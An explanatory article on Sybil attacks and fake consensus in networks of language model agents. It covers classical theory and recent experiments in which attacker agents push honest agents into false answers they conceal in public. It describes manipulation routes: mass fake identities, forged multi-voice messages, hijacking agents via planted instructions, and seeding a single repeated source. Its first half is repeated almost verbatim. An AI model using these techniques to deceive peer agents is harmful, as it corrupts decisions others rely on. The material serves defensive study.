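# Defending Networks of Language Model Agents Against Sybil Attacks and Fake Consensus

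## What is a Sybil attack, and how does it threaten agents that listen to each other?

In a Sybil attack, one party on a network poses as many and so gains influence that the network's rules reserve for many separate parties. Researchers first described the attack for file-sharing and storage networks. It now also threatens language model agents, which are programs in which a large language model plans and acts in a loop using software tools. These agents often consult one another and treat agreement among their peers as evidence.

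Suppose a company's purchasing agent is deciding whether to order from a supplier it has never used. It asks ten other agents on an open network whether the supplier delivers on time. Six say yes and four say no, but the supplier runs all six accounts that said yes, each with a different name and writing style. Suppose also that the purchasing agent starts with even odds and assumes that each peer is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each answer then shifts the odds by a factor of four, so with two more yeses than noes, the agent calculates odds of 16 to 1 that the supplier delivers on time. If it knew the supplier ran those six accounts and ignored their answers, the other four would give odds of 256 to 1 against.

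The supplier in this example is a controller, meaning the person, organisation or program behind one or more identities. An identity is a name, key or account under which a controller sends messages. A controller can hold several identities without attacking anyone, as when a large firm runs twenty agents and gives each its own name. Identities become Sybil identities when a single attacker presents them as separate parties. This creates fake consensus, which is apparent agreement among many parties that comes from one controller or one source. The purchasing agent is the aggregator, the agent or rule that combines several reports into one belief or decision. The four peers who answered no are honest agents. They follow their instructions and the attacker does not control them, but they may still be wrong about the supplier.

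The name "Sybil attack" comes from *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman whose doctors diagnosed her with multiple personalities. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the name to his colleague John Douceur, whose 2002 paper made it the standard term. An older word from the Cypherpunks mailing list, "pseudospoofing", was not widely adopted.

### Douceur's result

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines peer-to-peer systems that protect themselves through redundancy. Such a system might store a file on several remote machines so that no single one can lose or alter it. This protection is worthless if the several machines are actually the same machine. A computer on a network can't observe remote machines directly, only the identities they present. It has three possible sources of information about what lies behind those identities: a trusted agency, its own tests,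 and reports from other parties.

Douceur concludes that without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. A machine can test strangers by demanding work that one party could not do for many identities at once, but this test is reliable only if all parties have nearly equal resources and the whole system tests every identity at the same time. Accepting identities that others vouch for doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough group of false identities can vouch for any number of new ones. Douceur proved these results in a model that favours the defender, where every message arrives and no one can break the cryptography.

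The authority can be implicit. One storage system that Douceur discusses identified each machine partly by its internet address, so it depended on the body that allocates those addresses, whether or not its designers saw that body as an authority. A planned privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much of the protection this provided. Similarly, an agent network that asks for a phone number or a payment card at registration relies on telephone companies and banks.

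Even if a Sybil attack is "always possible", it may take more resources than it is worth to the attacker. Most practical defences work by increasing the resources an attack requires.

### Why the number of parties matters

The theory of fault tolerance studies groups that must act together even though some members misbehave. Its best-known result comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors. The loyal generals must all agree on the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his order. A Byzantine agent, like a traitorous general, may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different peers.

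Three generals cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will agree if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they were ordered to do. In one situation, the commander is loyal and orders both to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. In another, the commander is the traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second reports this truthfully. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both situations, so he cannot tell them apart. He must obey the loyal commander in the first, so he also attacks in the second. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey his order to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. With a fourth general, each loyal lieutenant can follow the majority of three reports,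 and they all do the same thing.

Lamport and colleagues extended the argument to groups of any size by letting each of the three generals play the part of a third of an army. Agreement among *n* parties, of which *f* are Byzantine, requires

n ≥ 3f + 1

and they gave a procedure that works whenever this condition holds. The bound applies to the standard setting without signatures, where a sender has full control over what a message contains, including what it reports of other people's messages.

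Now let an attacker join a network of ten honest parties. With four Sybil identities there are 14 parties, and the bound asks for at least 13, so agreement is still possible. With a fifth identity there are 15 parties and the bound asks for 16. One more registration has carried the network past the point where any procedure can guarantee agreement. Counted by controllers, the network has only eleven members, and eleven members with one identity each could have tolerated three traitors. Douceur put the loss as a fraction: if a system can tolerate a share φ of faulty identities and each attacker can present *g* of them, it can tolerate only a share φ/*g* of faulty parties. (That is slightly too gloomy, since the extra identities also enlarge the total. With a limit of one third and five identities each, the formula gives one in fifteen, and the true figure is close to one in eleven.)

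The generals also needed a way to combine their opinions into a plan, and Lamport and colleagues suggested a simple majority vote for yes-or-no decisions. A small number of traitors can then swing the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad. This argument for majority voting holds only if there are few traitors. In the supplier case, the four honest peers are outvoted even though they agree completely.

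Signatures let a group tolerate more corrupt members, but they do not prevent Sybil attacks. *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* (Katz, 2021) explains that if all parties start with a trusted list of each other's public keys, a sender can broadcast a message consistently to the whole group however many members are corrupt. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, explains the difference through the proof of the older bound, in which the corrupt party runs imaginary copies of the honest ones and answers in their names. This is itself a kind of Sybil attack, and trusted keys make the impersonation impossible. Another post on Decentralized Thoughts (2019) shows that the limit of one third returns when messages can be delayed for unpredictable lengths of time, even with trusted keys. Someone also has to draw up the list of keys, and Douceur assumed that no such authority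 exists. Consistent broadcast guarantees only that everyone hears the same statement from a given key, so the supplier can still hold six keys and send six false answers with valid signatures.

### What is different about language model agents

The 3f + 1 bound concerns whether a reliable procedure exists, but a group of prompted language models may not carry one out. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of four to sixteen agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50, with no agent preferring any particular number. Even with no attacker present, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Most of the failed runs ran out of time. The experiments also assumed that no agent could forge an identity, so a Sybil attack would be an additional problem.

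Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found similar failures well within the range where agreement is theoretically achievable. They restored agreement almost completely with a classical filter that discards the *B* highest and *B* lowest proposals before each agent sees them, where *B* is the assumed maximum number of attackers. The filter still worked when they set *B* too high, but it needs some upper limit on the number of attackers, and an attacker who can add identities freely removes that limit. Both teams used small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Stronger models may well agree more often, but that would not limit how many identities an attacker can add.

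Judging a supplier also differs from agreeing on an arbitrary number. The purchasing agent reads ten messages and forms a view without a formal vote, so there are no ballots for a protocol to reject and no threshold fixed beforehand. The messages also contain arguments, and a Sybil identity can invent a delivery record, answer an honest peer's objection, or say that another Sybil identity sounds convincing. The attacker wants to change what the agent believes, meaning the answer it would give or act on, more than the tally of positions. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Believed but Not Said* that attackers who only posted messages changed other agents' private answers more than what those agents said in the discussion. A count of public positions can therefore look unaffected even when the beliefs behind it have shifted.

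The classical model assumes that a loyal general keeps following the algorithm whatever the traitors tell him. A language model agent may break this assumption by showing conformity, which means abandoning the answer it would give alone for the one its peers give. It then repeats the false claim even though no attacker controls it, and the next agent that consults its peers counts it as one more independent source.

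Lamport and colleagues also assumed that the receiver of a message knows who sent it. This assumption often fails among agents. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems whose messages typically carry no cryptographic authentication, so an agent infers who is speaking from role descriptions and the flow of the conversation, both of which an attacker can imitate in text.

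### Four ways to fake agreement

In a classical Sybil attack, one attacker registers many identities. *Security of Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who generates thousands of agents with forged "agent cards", the profiles through which agents advertise themselves, registers them with a coordinating server, and uses their votes to reverse a legitimate group decision. The attack can also work without forged credentials. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines it as one adversary orchestrating many distinct agent identities, each valid on its own. The other agents are deceived only in thinking that different parties control these identities. Limiting each controller to one identity would end this form of the attack, if the limit could be enforced.

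An attacker can also forge several voices inside one message. Many multi-agent systems give an agent its peers' answers as one long stretch of text, so a single message can be written to look like several. In *MAD-Spear*, Cui and Du (2025) studied this in debates between agents, where a few compromised agents each posed as a crowd and drew the others towards a wrong answer. Limits on registration don't stop this attack, because it adds no new participants. The defence has to count each message as one voice, whatever its text contains.

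An attacker can also get past identity checks by taking over real agents. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or document, an agent reads them, and from then on it works for the attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts this as a route to a Sybil attack, alongside multiple registration. If the supplier had captured six agents belonging to six established companies, they would pass every identity check even though the supplier controlled all their answers. Their accounts would be old, their owners distinct and verified, and their records possibly excellent.

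The remaining way requires neither a false identity nor a dishonest agent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In the first group, one analyst has read the firm's audited accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the second group, the analysts give different, detailed arguments, but all three drew them from the same credit-rating report. Each group produces three reports, perhaps with the same level of confidence, but the second group has only one evidence root, the original observation or document from which its reports derive.

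Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds to the apparent support for a claim but contributes no information beyond the reports already in hand. Reports that share a source can still add information, since two readers may take different facts from the same document. But six agents that copy one sentence from one article provide only one piece of evidence. This happens without any attacker when agents search the same web or summarise each other's summaries. An attacker can also cause it by publishing one favourable article about the supplier and waiting for honest agents to find it. If six separately controlled agents repeat the article, even a perfect count of controllers would come to six, although all their evidence comes from one source.

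### Where the attack matters

Debate and voting panels are the most direct target, because they use several agents so that the agents can check one another. When one company creates every agent on a panel, outsiders cannot register extra members, but they can still use the material the agents read to forge messages, hijack agents and plant repeated sources. Panels that admit outside participants also face the classical Sybil attack. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network in which models rank each other's answers to choose a winner. Its design accounts for colluding identities that submit low-effort answers, rank one another highly and mark honest participants down.

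## What is a Sybil attack, and how does it threaten agents that listen to each other?

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many and so gains influence that a network's rules reserve for many separate parties. Researchers first described the attack for file-sharing and storage networks. It can now also affect language model agents, which are programs in which a large language model plans and acts in a loop with software tools. These agents often consult one another and treat agreement among their peers as evidence.

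Suppose a company's purchasing agent has to decide whether to order from a supplier it has never used. It asks ten other agents on an open network whether the supplier delivers on time. Six answer yes and four answer no, but the supplier runs all six accounts that answered yes, using a different name and writing style for each. If the purchasing agent starts with even odds and assumes that each peer is independently right 80 percent of the time, each answer changes the odds by a factor of four. With two more yeses than noes, the odds become 16 to 1 in the supplier's favour. If the agent knew that the supplier ran the six accounts and ignored their answers, the other four would make the odds 256 to 1 against.

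The supplier in this example is a controller, meaning the person, organisation or program behind one or more identities. An identity is a name, key or account under which a controller sends messages. Identities become Sybil identities when a single attacker presents them as separate parties. A controller may also hold several identities legitimately, as when a large firm runs twenty agents and gives each its own name. A Sybil attack creates fake consensus, which is apparent agreement among many parties that comes from one controller or one source. The purchasing agent is the aggregator, the agent or rule that turns several reports into one belief or decision. The four peers who answered no are honest agents, meaning that they follow their instructions and the attacker does not control them, though they may still be wrong about the supplier.

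The name comes from *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman whose doctors diagnosed her with multiple personalities. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the name to his colleague John Douceur, whose 2002 paper made it the standard term. An older term from the Cypherpunks mailing list, "pseudospoofing", never caught on.

### Douceur's result

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined peer-to-peer systems that protect themselves through redundancy, for example by storing a file on several remote machines so that no single machine can lose or alter it. This protection is worthless if the several machines are really one. A computer on a network can observe only identities, not the machines behind them. It has three possible sources of information about those machines: an agency it trusts, tests it runs itself, and reports from other parties.

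Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. A machine can test strangers by demanding work that one party could not do for many identities at once, but this test is reliable only if all parties have nearly equal resources and the system tests every identity at the same moment. Relying on the word of others is also unsafe, because a large enough group of false identities can vouch for any number of new ones. Douceur proved these results in a model that favours the defender, where every message arrives and no one can break the cryptography.

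The authority can be implicit. One storage system that Douceur discusses identified each machine partly by its internet address, so it depended on the body that allocates addresses. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much of that protection. An agent network that requires a phone number or payment card at registration similarly relies on telephone companies and banks.

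That a Sybil attack is "always possible" doesn't tell us how many resources it takes or whether it is worthwhile for the attacker. Many practical defences work by increasing the resources required.

### Why the number of parties matters

The theory of fault tolerance studies how groups can act together when some members misbehave. Its best-known result comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of them are traitors. The loyal generals must all settle on the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his order. A Byzantine agent is the counterpart of a traitor and may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different peers.

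Three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if even one of them is a traitor. Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they were ordered to do. In the first case, the commander is loyal and orders both to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that his order was to retreat. In the second case, the commander is the traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second reports this truthfully. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he cannot tell them apart. He has to obey a loyal commander, so he attacks in both. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to obey his own order to retreat, so in the second case the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. With a fourth general, each lieutenant can follow the majority of three reports, and the loyal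 lieutenants always agree.

Lamport and colleagues extended the argument to larger groups by letting each of the three generals play the part of a third of an army. Agreement among *n* parties, of which *f* are Byzantine, requires

n ≥ 3f + 1

and they gave a procedure that works whenever this condition holds. The bound applies to the standard setting without signatures, where a sender has full control over what a message contains, including what it reports of other people's messages.

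Now let an attacker join a network of ten honest parties. With four Sybil identities there are 14 parties, and the bound asks for at least 13, so agreement is still possible. With a fifth identity there are 15 parties and the bound asks for 16. One more registration has carried the network past the point where any procedure can guarantee agreement. Counted by controllers, the network has only eleven members, and eleven members with one identity each could have tolerated three traitors. Douceur put the loss as a fraction: if a system can tolerate a share φ of faulty identities and each attacker can present *g* of them, it can tolerate only a share φ/*g* of faulty parties. (That is slightly too gloomy, since the extra identities also enlarge the total. With a limit of one third and five identities each, the formula gives one in fifteen, and the true figure is close to one in eleven.)

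The generals also needed a way to combine their opinions into a plan, and Lamport and colleagues suggested a simple majority vote for yes-or-no decisions. A small number of traitors can then swing the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad. This argument for majority voting depends on the traitors being few. In the supplier case, the four honest peers lose the vote even though they agree completely.

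Signatures can lift the one-third limit on corrupt members, but they don't prevent Sybil attacks. As Katz (2021) summarises in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*, if all parties start with a trusted list of each other's public keys, a sender can broadcast a message consistently to the whole group however many members are corrupt. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, explains why through the proof of the one-third limit. In that proof, the corrupt party simulates copies of the honest parties and answers in their names, which is itself a kind of Sybil attack, and trusted keys make this impersonation impossible. Another post on Decentralized Thoughts (2019) shows that the limit returns when messages can suffer unpredictable delays. Someone also has to draw up the list of keys, which requires the authority that Douceur assumed was absent. Consistent broadcast guarantees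 only that everyone hears the same statement from a given key, so the supplier can still hold six keys and validly sign six false answers.

### What is different about language model agents

The 3f + 1 bound concerns whether a reliable procedure exists, but a group of prompted language models may not carry one out. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of four to sixteen agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50, with no agent preferring any particular number. Even with no attacker, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and many of the rest ran out of time. The researchers assumed that identities could not be forged, so a Sybil attack would be an additional problem.

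Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found similar failures well within the conditions where agreement is theoretically possible. They restored agreement almost completely with a classical filter that discards the *B* highest and *B* lowest proposals before each agent makes its next one, where *B* is the assumed maximum number of attackers. The filter still worked when they set *B* higher than the actual number of attackers. But it needs some upper limit on that number, and there is none if an attacker can add identities freely. Both teams used small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Stronger models may well agree more often, but that would not limit how many identities an attacker could add.

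Judging a supplier also differs from agreeing on an arbitrary number. The purchasing agent reads ten messages and forms a view without a formal vote, so there are no ballots for a protocol to reject and no threshold fixed in advance. Because the messages are arguments, a Sybil identity can invent a delivery record, answer an honest peer's objection, or say that another Sybil identity sounds convincing. The attacker wants to change what the agent believes, meaning the answer it would give or act on, more than the tally of public positions. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that attackers who only posted messages changed other agents' private answers more than their statements in the discussion, so a count of public positions can look normal after beliefs have shifted.

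A language model agent may show conformity, which means abandoning the answer it would give alone for the one its peers give. It then repeats the false claim in good faith, and the next agent to ask its peers counts it as one more independent source. The classical model doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a loyal general keeps following the algorithm whatever the traitors tell him.

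Lamport and colleagues also assumed that the receiver of a message knows who sent it. This assumption often fails among agents. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems whose messages typically carry no cryptographic authentication, so an agent infers who is speaking from role descriptions and the conversation so far, both of which an attacker can imitate.

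### Four ways to fake agreement

In the classical Sybil attack, one attacker registers many identities. *Security of Internet of Agents* (2025) describes an attacker who generates thousands of agents with forged "agent cards" (the profiles agents use to advertise themselves), registers them all with a coordinating server, and floods a group vote to reverse a legitimate decision. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines the attack to include cases where one adversary controls many distinct agent identities that are each valid on their own. These identities mislead only by appearing to belong to different parties. A rule of one identity per controller would end this form of the attack if anyone could enforce it.

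An attacker can also forge answers from several agents inside one message, because agents commonly receive their peers' answers as one stretch of text. Cui and Du (2025) studied this attack in *MAD-Spear*, where a few compromised agents in a debate each posed as many and drew the others towards a wrong answer. The attacker registers no new participants, so limits on registration don't prevent the attack. A defence must count each message as coming from one participant, whatever its text contains.

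An attacker can also defeat identity checks by taking over real agents. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them starts working for the attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists compromising other agents as a route to a Sybil attack, alongside multiple registration. If the supplier had captured six agents belonging to six established companies, it would control all six answers, yet every identity check would succeed because the accounts would be old and their owners distinct and verified. The agents might also have excellent records.

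Agreement can also be weak evidence when every identity is genuine and every agent is honest, because the agents are all repeating one source. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, compares two groups of three analysts who predict that a firm will default. In the first group, one analyst has read the audited accounts, another has payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the second group, the analysts offer different and detailed arguments, all drawn from the same credit-rating report. Each group produces three reports, perhaps with the same level of confidence, but the second group has only one evidence root, the original observation or document on which its reports are based.

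Bara uses the term "epistemic Sybil" for a report that adds to the apparent support for a claim but contributes no information beyond the reports already in hand. Reports that share a source can still each be useful, since two readers may take different facts from the same document. But six agents that copy one sentence from one article provide only one piece of evidence. This happens without any attacker when agents search the same web or summarise each other's summaries. An attacker can also cause it by publishing one favourable article about the supplier and waiting for honest agents to find it. If six independently controlled agents repeat that article, even a perfect count of controllers would give six, although the evidence comes from one source.

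### Where the attack matters

Debate and voting panels are the most direct target, because they use several agents so that the agents can check one another. When one company creates every agent on a panel, outsiders cannot register extra members, but they can still attack through the material the agents read. Panels that admit outside participants also face the classical Sybil attack. *Fortytwo* (2025) presents a network in which models rank each other's answers to choose a winner, and its threat model covers colluding identities that submit low-effort answers, rank one another high and rank honest participants low.

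On open agent networks, any agent may meet any other, and no one has the authority to issue identities to them all. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any counterparty on such a network may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first. Accounts can also far outnumber the people behind them. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only a small fraction as many human owners as agents.

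In agent marketplaces, fake consensus often reaches the buyer as a score. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, lists two uses of multiple identities: manipulating reputation systems and wash trading, in which a seller trades with itself to simulate demand. Reid and colleagues illustrate reputation manipulation with an agent that holds four identities and uses three to report good dealings with the fourth. A purchasing agent that looks up the fourth sees a well-reviewed supplier but doesn't learn how many parties wrote the reviews.

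The effects of a Sybil attack last longer when agents share a knowledge base that they both write and consult. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a system in which agents review and vote on contributions, and new identities start with the smallest possible weight. But an attacker can use a program to create thousands of agents at almost no cost, and enough of them can still outweigh the established members. If a false entry gets through, honest agents may look it up and repeat it to one another long after the identities that voted for it have gone.

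## How much does false agreement change what an agent believes?

The six accounts in the supplier example matter only if their answers change what the purchasing agent believes. Language models don't update their odds by a fixed factor for each message they read, so we need experiments to find out how far false agreement moves them. Researchers usually measure conformity by placing a model among peers who give a false answer. The results vary widely. In one experiment, a single attacker led 45 percent of the honest agents in a group to the false answer. In another, seven unanimous peers changed only 13 percent of a model's answers.

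### One attacker among ten agents

Huang and colleagues ran group chats in which ten agents, all running on the same model, discussed one factual question for 16 rounds. Each chat had zero, one or three attackers, who argued for the same plausible but false answer and supported anyone who began to accept it. The attackers were told not to invent citations. Each honest agent had an ordinary persona, such as a historian or a journalist, and no warning that anyone might lie. Every agent spoke once per round in a shuffled order and could see the previous five rounds.

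After each round, the researchers asked every honest agent the factual question in a separate call that the other agents could not see. Another model judged whether the answer matched the truth, the attackers' claim, both or neither. The experiment covered six models and 143 questions from three public question sets, on facts such as a painter's birthplace or a novel's author. The researchers had dropped any question where a screening model tended to give the attackers' answer unprompted, so a false answer that appeared during a chat almost certainly came from the attackers.

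With no attacker, 0.6 percent of honest agents ended with the false answer. One attacker raised the average to 44.8 percent, with a range of 19 to 74 percent, and three attackers raised it to 60.5 percent. A judge from a different model family relabelled 200 of the private answers. Adjusting for its disagreements lowered the three-attacker average only to 57.8 percent.

The other honest agents gave little protection on average. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attacker and one honest agent, so that the attacker wrote half of the messages instead of a tenth. The honest agent ended with the false answer 45.6 percent of the time, compared with 39.3 percent for honest agents in groups of ten on the same questions. This difference is not statistically significant, and the effect went in opposite directions for different models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ended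 with the false answer 83.3 percent of the time as the only honest agent and 45.9 percent in the group. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rates were 46.7 percent as the only honest agent and 70.7 percent in the group. Each model faced only 30 questions in this comparison, so the figures for individual models are rough.

Working in a group seems to protect agents more when they have different information. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) describes a trading system attacked with consistently negative social media signals. In one version, a single agent read social media, news and company fundamentals and chose the investments. In another, three analysts passed their views to two coordinators, who conferred before a final agent decided. The single agent's beliefs shifted more and its investments performed much worse. In the group chats, by contrast, all ten agents ran on the same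 model and could consult only their own memory and one another.

A model's accuracy before discussion poorly predicted whether it would keep its correct answers. On one question set, GPT-OSS-120B and Tencent's HY3 each knew 85 percent of the facts before any discussion. With three attackers present, GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer on 80 percent of the facts it had known, and HY3 on 25 percent. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in single exchanges on yes-or-no classification tasks, models that were more certain when alone were not more resistant to their peers, and some small models resisted as well as larger ones. A developer who wants a robust agent would have to test it under peer pressure, since its score on ordinary questions may reveal little about how well it resists.

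### What agents say in public and answer in private

The transcripts of these chats greatly understated how often honest agents privately gave the false answer. Huang and colleagues compared public messages with private answers on "exposed" turns, meaning messages that an honest agent wrote after at least one attacker had spoken. With three attackers, honest agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6 percent of exposed turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7 percent. When an agent's private answer was false, the agent publicly endorsed the claim about a third of the time. More often it ignored the claim or hedged, and in 7.4 percent of cases it rejected the claim.

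In one chat about the birthplace of the painter Jan van de Cappelle, three attackers argued for Orchies. The correct answer is Amsterdam. Before the second round, an honest agent called Grace had already answered Orchies in private. In the chat, Grace wrote that many participants had come across Amsterdam, praised two of the attackers for their confidence, and asked what might explain the discrepancy. An observer would probably have thought Grace was undecided. After the round, Grace again answered Orchies in private and added that many sources wrongly gave Amsterdam.

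Timing probably explains little of the gap. An agent might speak while still holding the true answer and change its mind later in the round, but in 87.7 percent of the turns with a false answer after the round, the agent had already given the false answer before it. The wording of the private question is a more serious concern. Agents had to answer from their own knowledge and the discussion, so they might have reported what the group had said. To check this, the researchers took a sample of the saved chats and asked the same agents what they themselves believed. The share with the false answer fell only from 58.8 to 53.1 percent. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made almost no difference, so the agents were not just trying to stay consistent with their public statements.

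These checks justify the word "belief" only if it means the answer an agent gives from its current context. They don't show a lasting change in the model, which would presumably return to its original answer in a fresh conversation.

Most earlier studies of conformity, in people and in language models, found the opposite pattern, in which participants agree in public but keep their own view in private. Huang and colleagues saw little of this. Agents that still held the true answer endorsed the false one in only 2.3 percent of their turns, though they explicitly rejected it in just 61.9 percent. Huang and colleagues compare their findings with research on persistent minorities in human groups, who tend to change others' private judgments more than their public behaviour.

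A purchasing agent could therefore discuss the supplier with its peers, sound sceptical throughout, and then place the order.

### How honest agents pass on a false answer

Much of the false answer's spread came through honest agents that had already adopted it. With three attackers present, an agent that did not yet hold the false answer had a 9 percent chance of adopting it in a given round if no other honest agent had done so. If five or more had, the chance was 66 percent. This difference alone doesn't prove that converts persuaded other agents, because a question that is easy to get wrong would produce many converts anyway. But the chance rose with each additional convert, up to four, in all six models.

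Agents adopted false answers quickly. Five of the six models reached half of their final level of false answers within one round, and about 80 percent of the eventual damage had occurred by round four. GPT-OSS-120B changed more slowly. It had the lowest share of false answers after the first round, at 23 percent, but the highest at the end, at 76 percent. Few agents later returned to the correct answer, so a review at the end of a discussion would usually come too late to prevent the change.

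An agent's public statements were also related to its later beliefs. Among agents that began a round with the true answer, 2.3 percent of those that publicly corrected the false claim held the false answer afterwards, compared with 39.7 percent of those that endorsed it. Some endorsers may have changed their minds during the round before they spoke. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues looked only at agents that spoke first in a round, and the figures were still 1.8 and 27.8 percent. Correcting the claim may help an agent keep the true answer, or the agents that correct it may already have been harder to persuade. The researchers did not test whether instructing agents to correct the claim early would protect the group.

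### Seven wrong peers and a single answer

A different kind of experiment shows a model its peers' answers once and then asks for its own. The design goes back to the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth. Everyone else in the room was working for Asch and sometimes gave the same obviously wrong answer. The real participants went along with it about 32 percent of the time. When one other person gave the correct answer, the rate fell to about 5.5 percent.

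*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted this design for 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model saw seven peers give the same wrong answer to a question with only one correct answer. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line task. On average, the models conformed in 13.3 percent of trials, meaning that they dropped the answer they gave alone and adopted their peers' wrong answer. One small model had a conformity rate of 40.8 percent, and the rates for the others were no higher than 16.9 percent.

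The models in this experiment gave their peers much less weight than the purchasing agent did in the supplier example. If that agent treated seven unanimous peers as independent and 80 percent reliable, it would calculate odds of 16,384 to 1 in favour of their answer and accept it nearly every time.

How much a model conformed depended on who its peers appeared to be. The researchers told each model that it belonged to a group and labelled its peers as members of the same group or of another one. Some groups reflected real differences, such as AI systems and humans or different families of models, while others were arbitrary, such as Group Blue and Group Green. Averaged over the three kinds of grouping, conformity rose to 16.7 percent when the wrong peers shared the model's label and fell to 7.6 percent when they had the opposing one. The arbitrary colours produced the largest drop, to 4.2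 percent. But when the majority was labelled human, conformity was 11.8 percent, which is not significantly different from the rate without labels.

Adding one correct ally did little to reduce conformity. When the wrong majority and the ally both shared the model's label, conformity was 16.4 percent, almost the same as with no ally. When only the majority shared it, conformity was 21.4 percent, higher than with no ally. When only the ally shared it, conformity fell slightly, from 7.6 to 5.2 percent.

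Allies were more useful in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026). In every setting tested, honest agents gave up correct answers less often when an honest agent from a different model family was added to a debate with an attacker. That ally took part in the debate, while the ally in Soffer's experiment was one answer in a list of eight, so an honest agent may need the chance to argue its case to help.

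When nobody checks labels, an attacker can gain influence by claiming whichever one suits the target. An attacker whose identities claimed to be from the target's own model family, or just from its team, could expect more conformity than one whose identities looked like outsiders. Credentials had an even larger effect. When the model itself had no group label, seven wrong peers described as "safety-aligned" produced 19.6 percent conformity, compared with 6.2 percent for peers described as lacking that status. The researchers supplied these descriptions, and the models could not check them. An agent on an open network often can't check a peer's description of itself either.

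### Does the number of attackers matter?

In the ten-agent chats, three attackers caused 60.5 percent of honest agents to give false answers, and one attacker caused 44.8 percent to do so. A rule that limited an attacker to one identity would therefore have left about three quarters of the harm in place. The number of agents converted was nearly the same in both cases, about four of seven honest agents with three attackers and about four of nine with one.

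The extra identities matter more if someone counts votes at the end. With one attacker, about five of the ten agents would support the false answer, counting the attacker, and with three attackers, about seven would. Limiting identities therefore protects a vote more than it protects the beliefs of the agents who discuss the question beforehand.

In another experiment, the number of attackers made a much larger difference to the agent's own judgment. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave one agent the answers and reasons of five peers and asked it for a single decision. Between zero and five of the peers argued for a wrong answer. Most models lost little accuracy with one or two wrong peers, but their accuracy dropped sharply once three of the five were wrong. Gemma 3 12B fell below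 10 percent accuracy when all five were wrong. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, lost accuracy steadily from the first wrong peer.

The difference probably arises because attackers could influence the honest peers in only one of the studies. Ko and colleagues had each honest peer answer without seeing the attackers' messages, so two attackers always faced three independent answers. In the group chats of Huang and colleagues, an attacker could persuade honest agents, who then added to the apparent support for the false answer. A single attacker can therefore gain a majority without registering more identities. If this explanation is right, limiting identities should work better in systems where agents commit to an answer before they read anyone else's.

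*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) fits this explanation. It studied a layered system in which three agents in the final layer each passed an answer to an aggregator. The system won 60 percent of its head-to-head comparisons with no deceptive agents in that layer, and 54, 47 and 31 percent with one, two and three. Agents in the same layer don't discuss their answers, so a deceptive agent there can't persuade the others, and each additional one lowered the win rate further.

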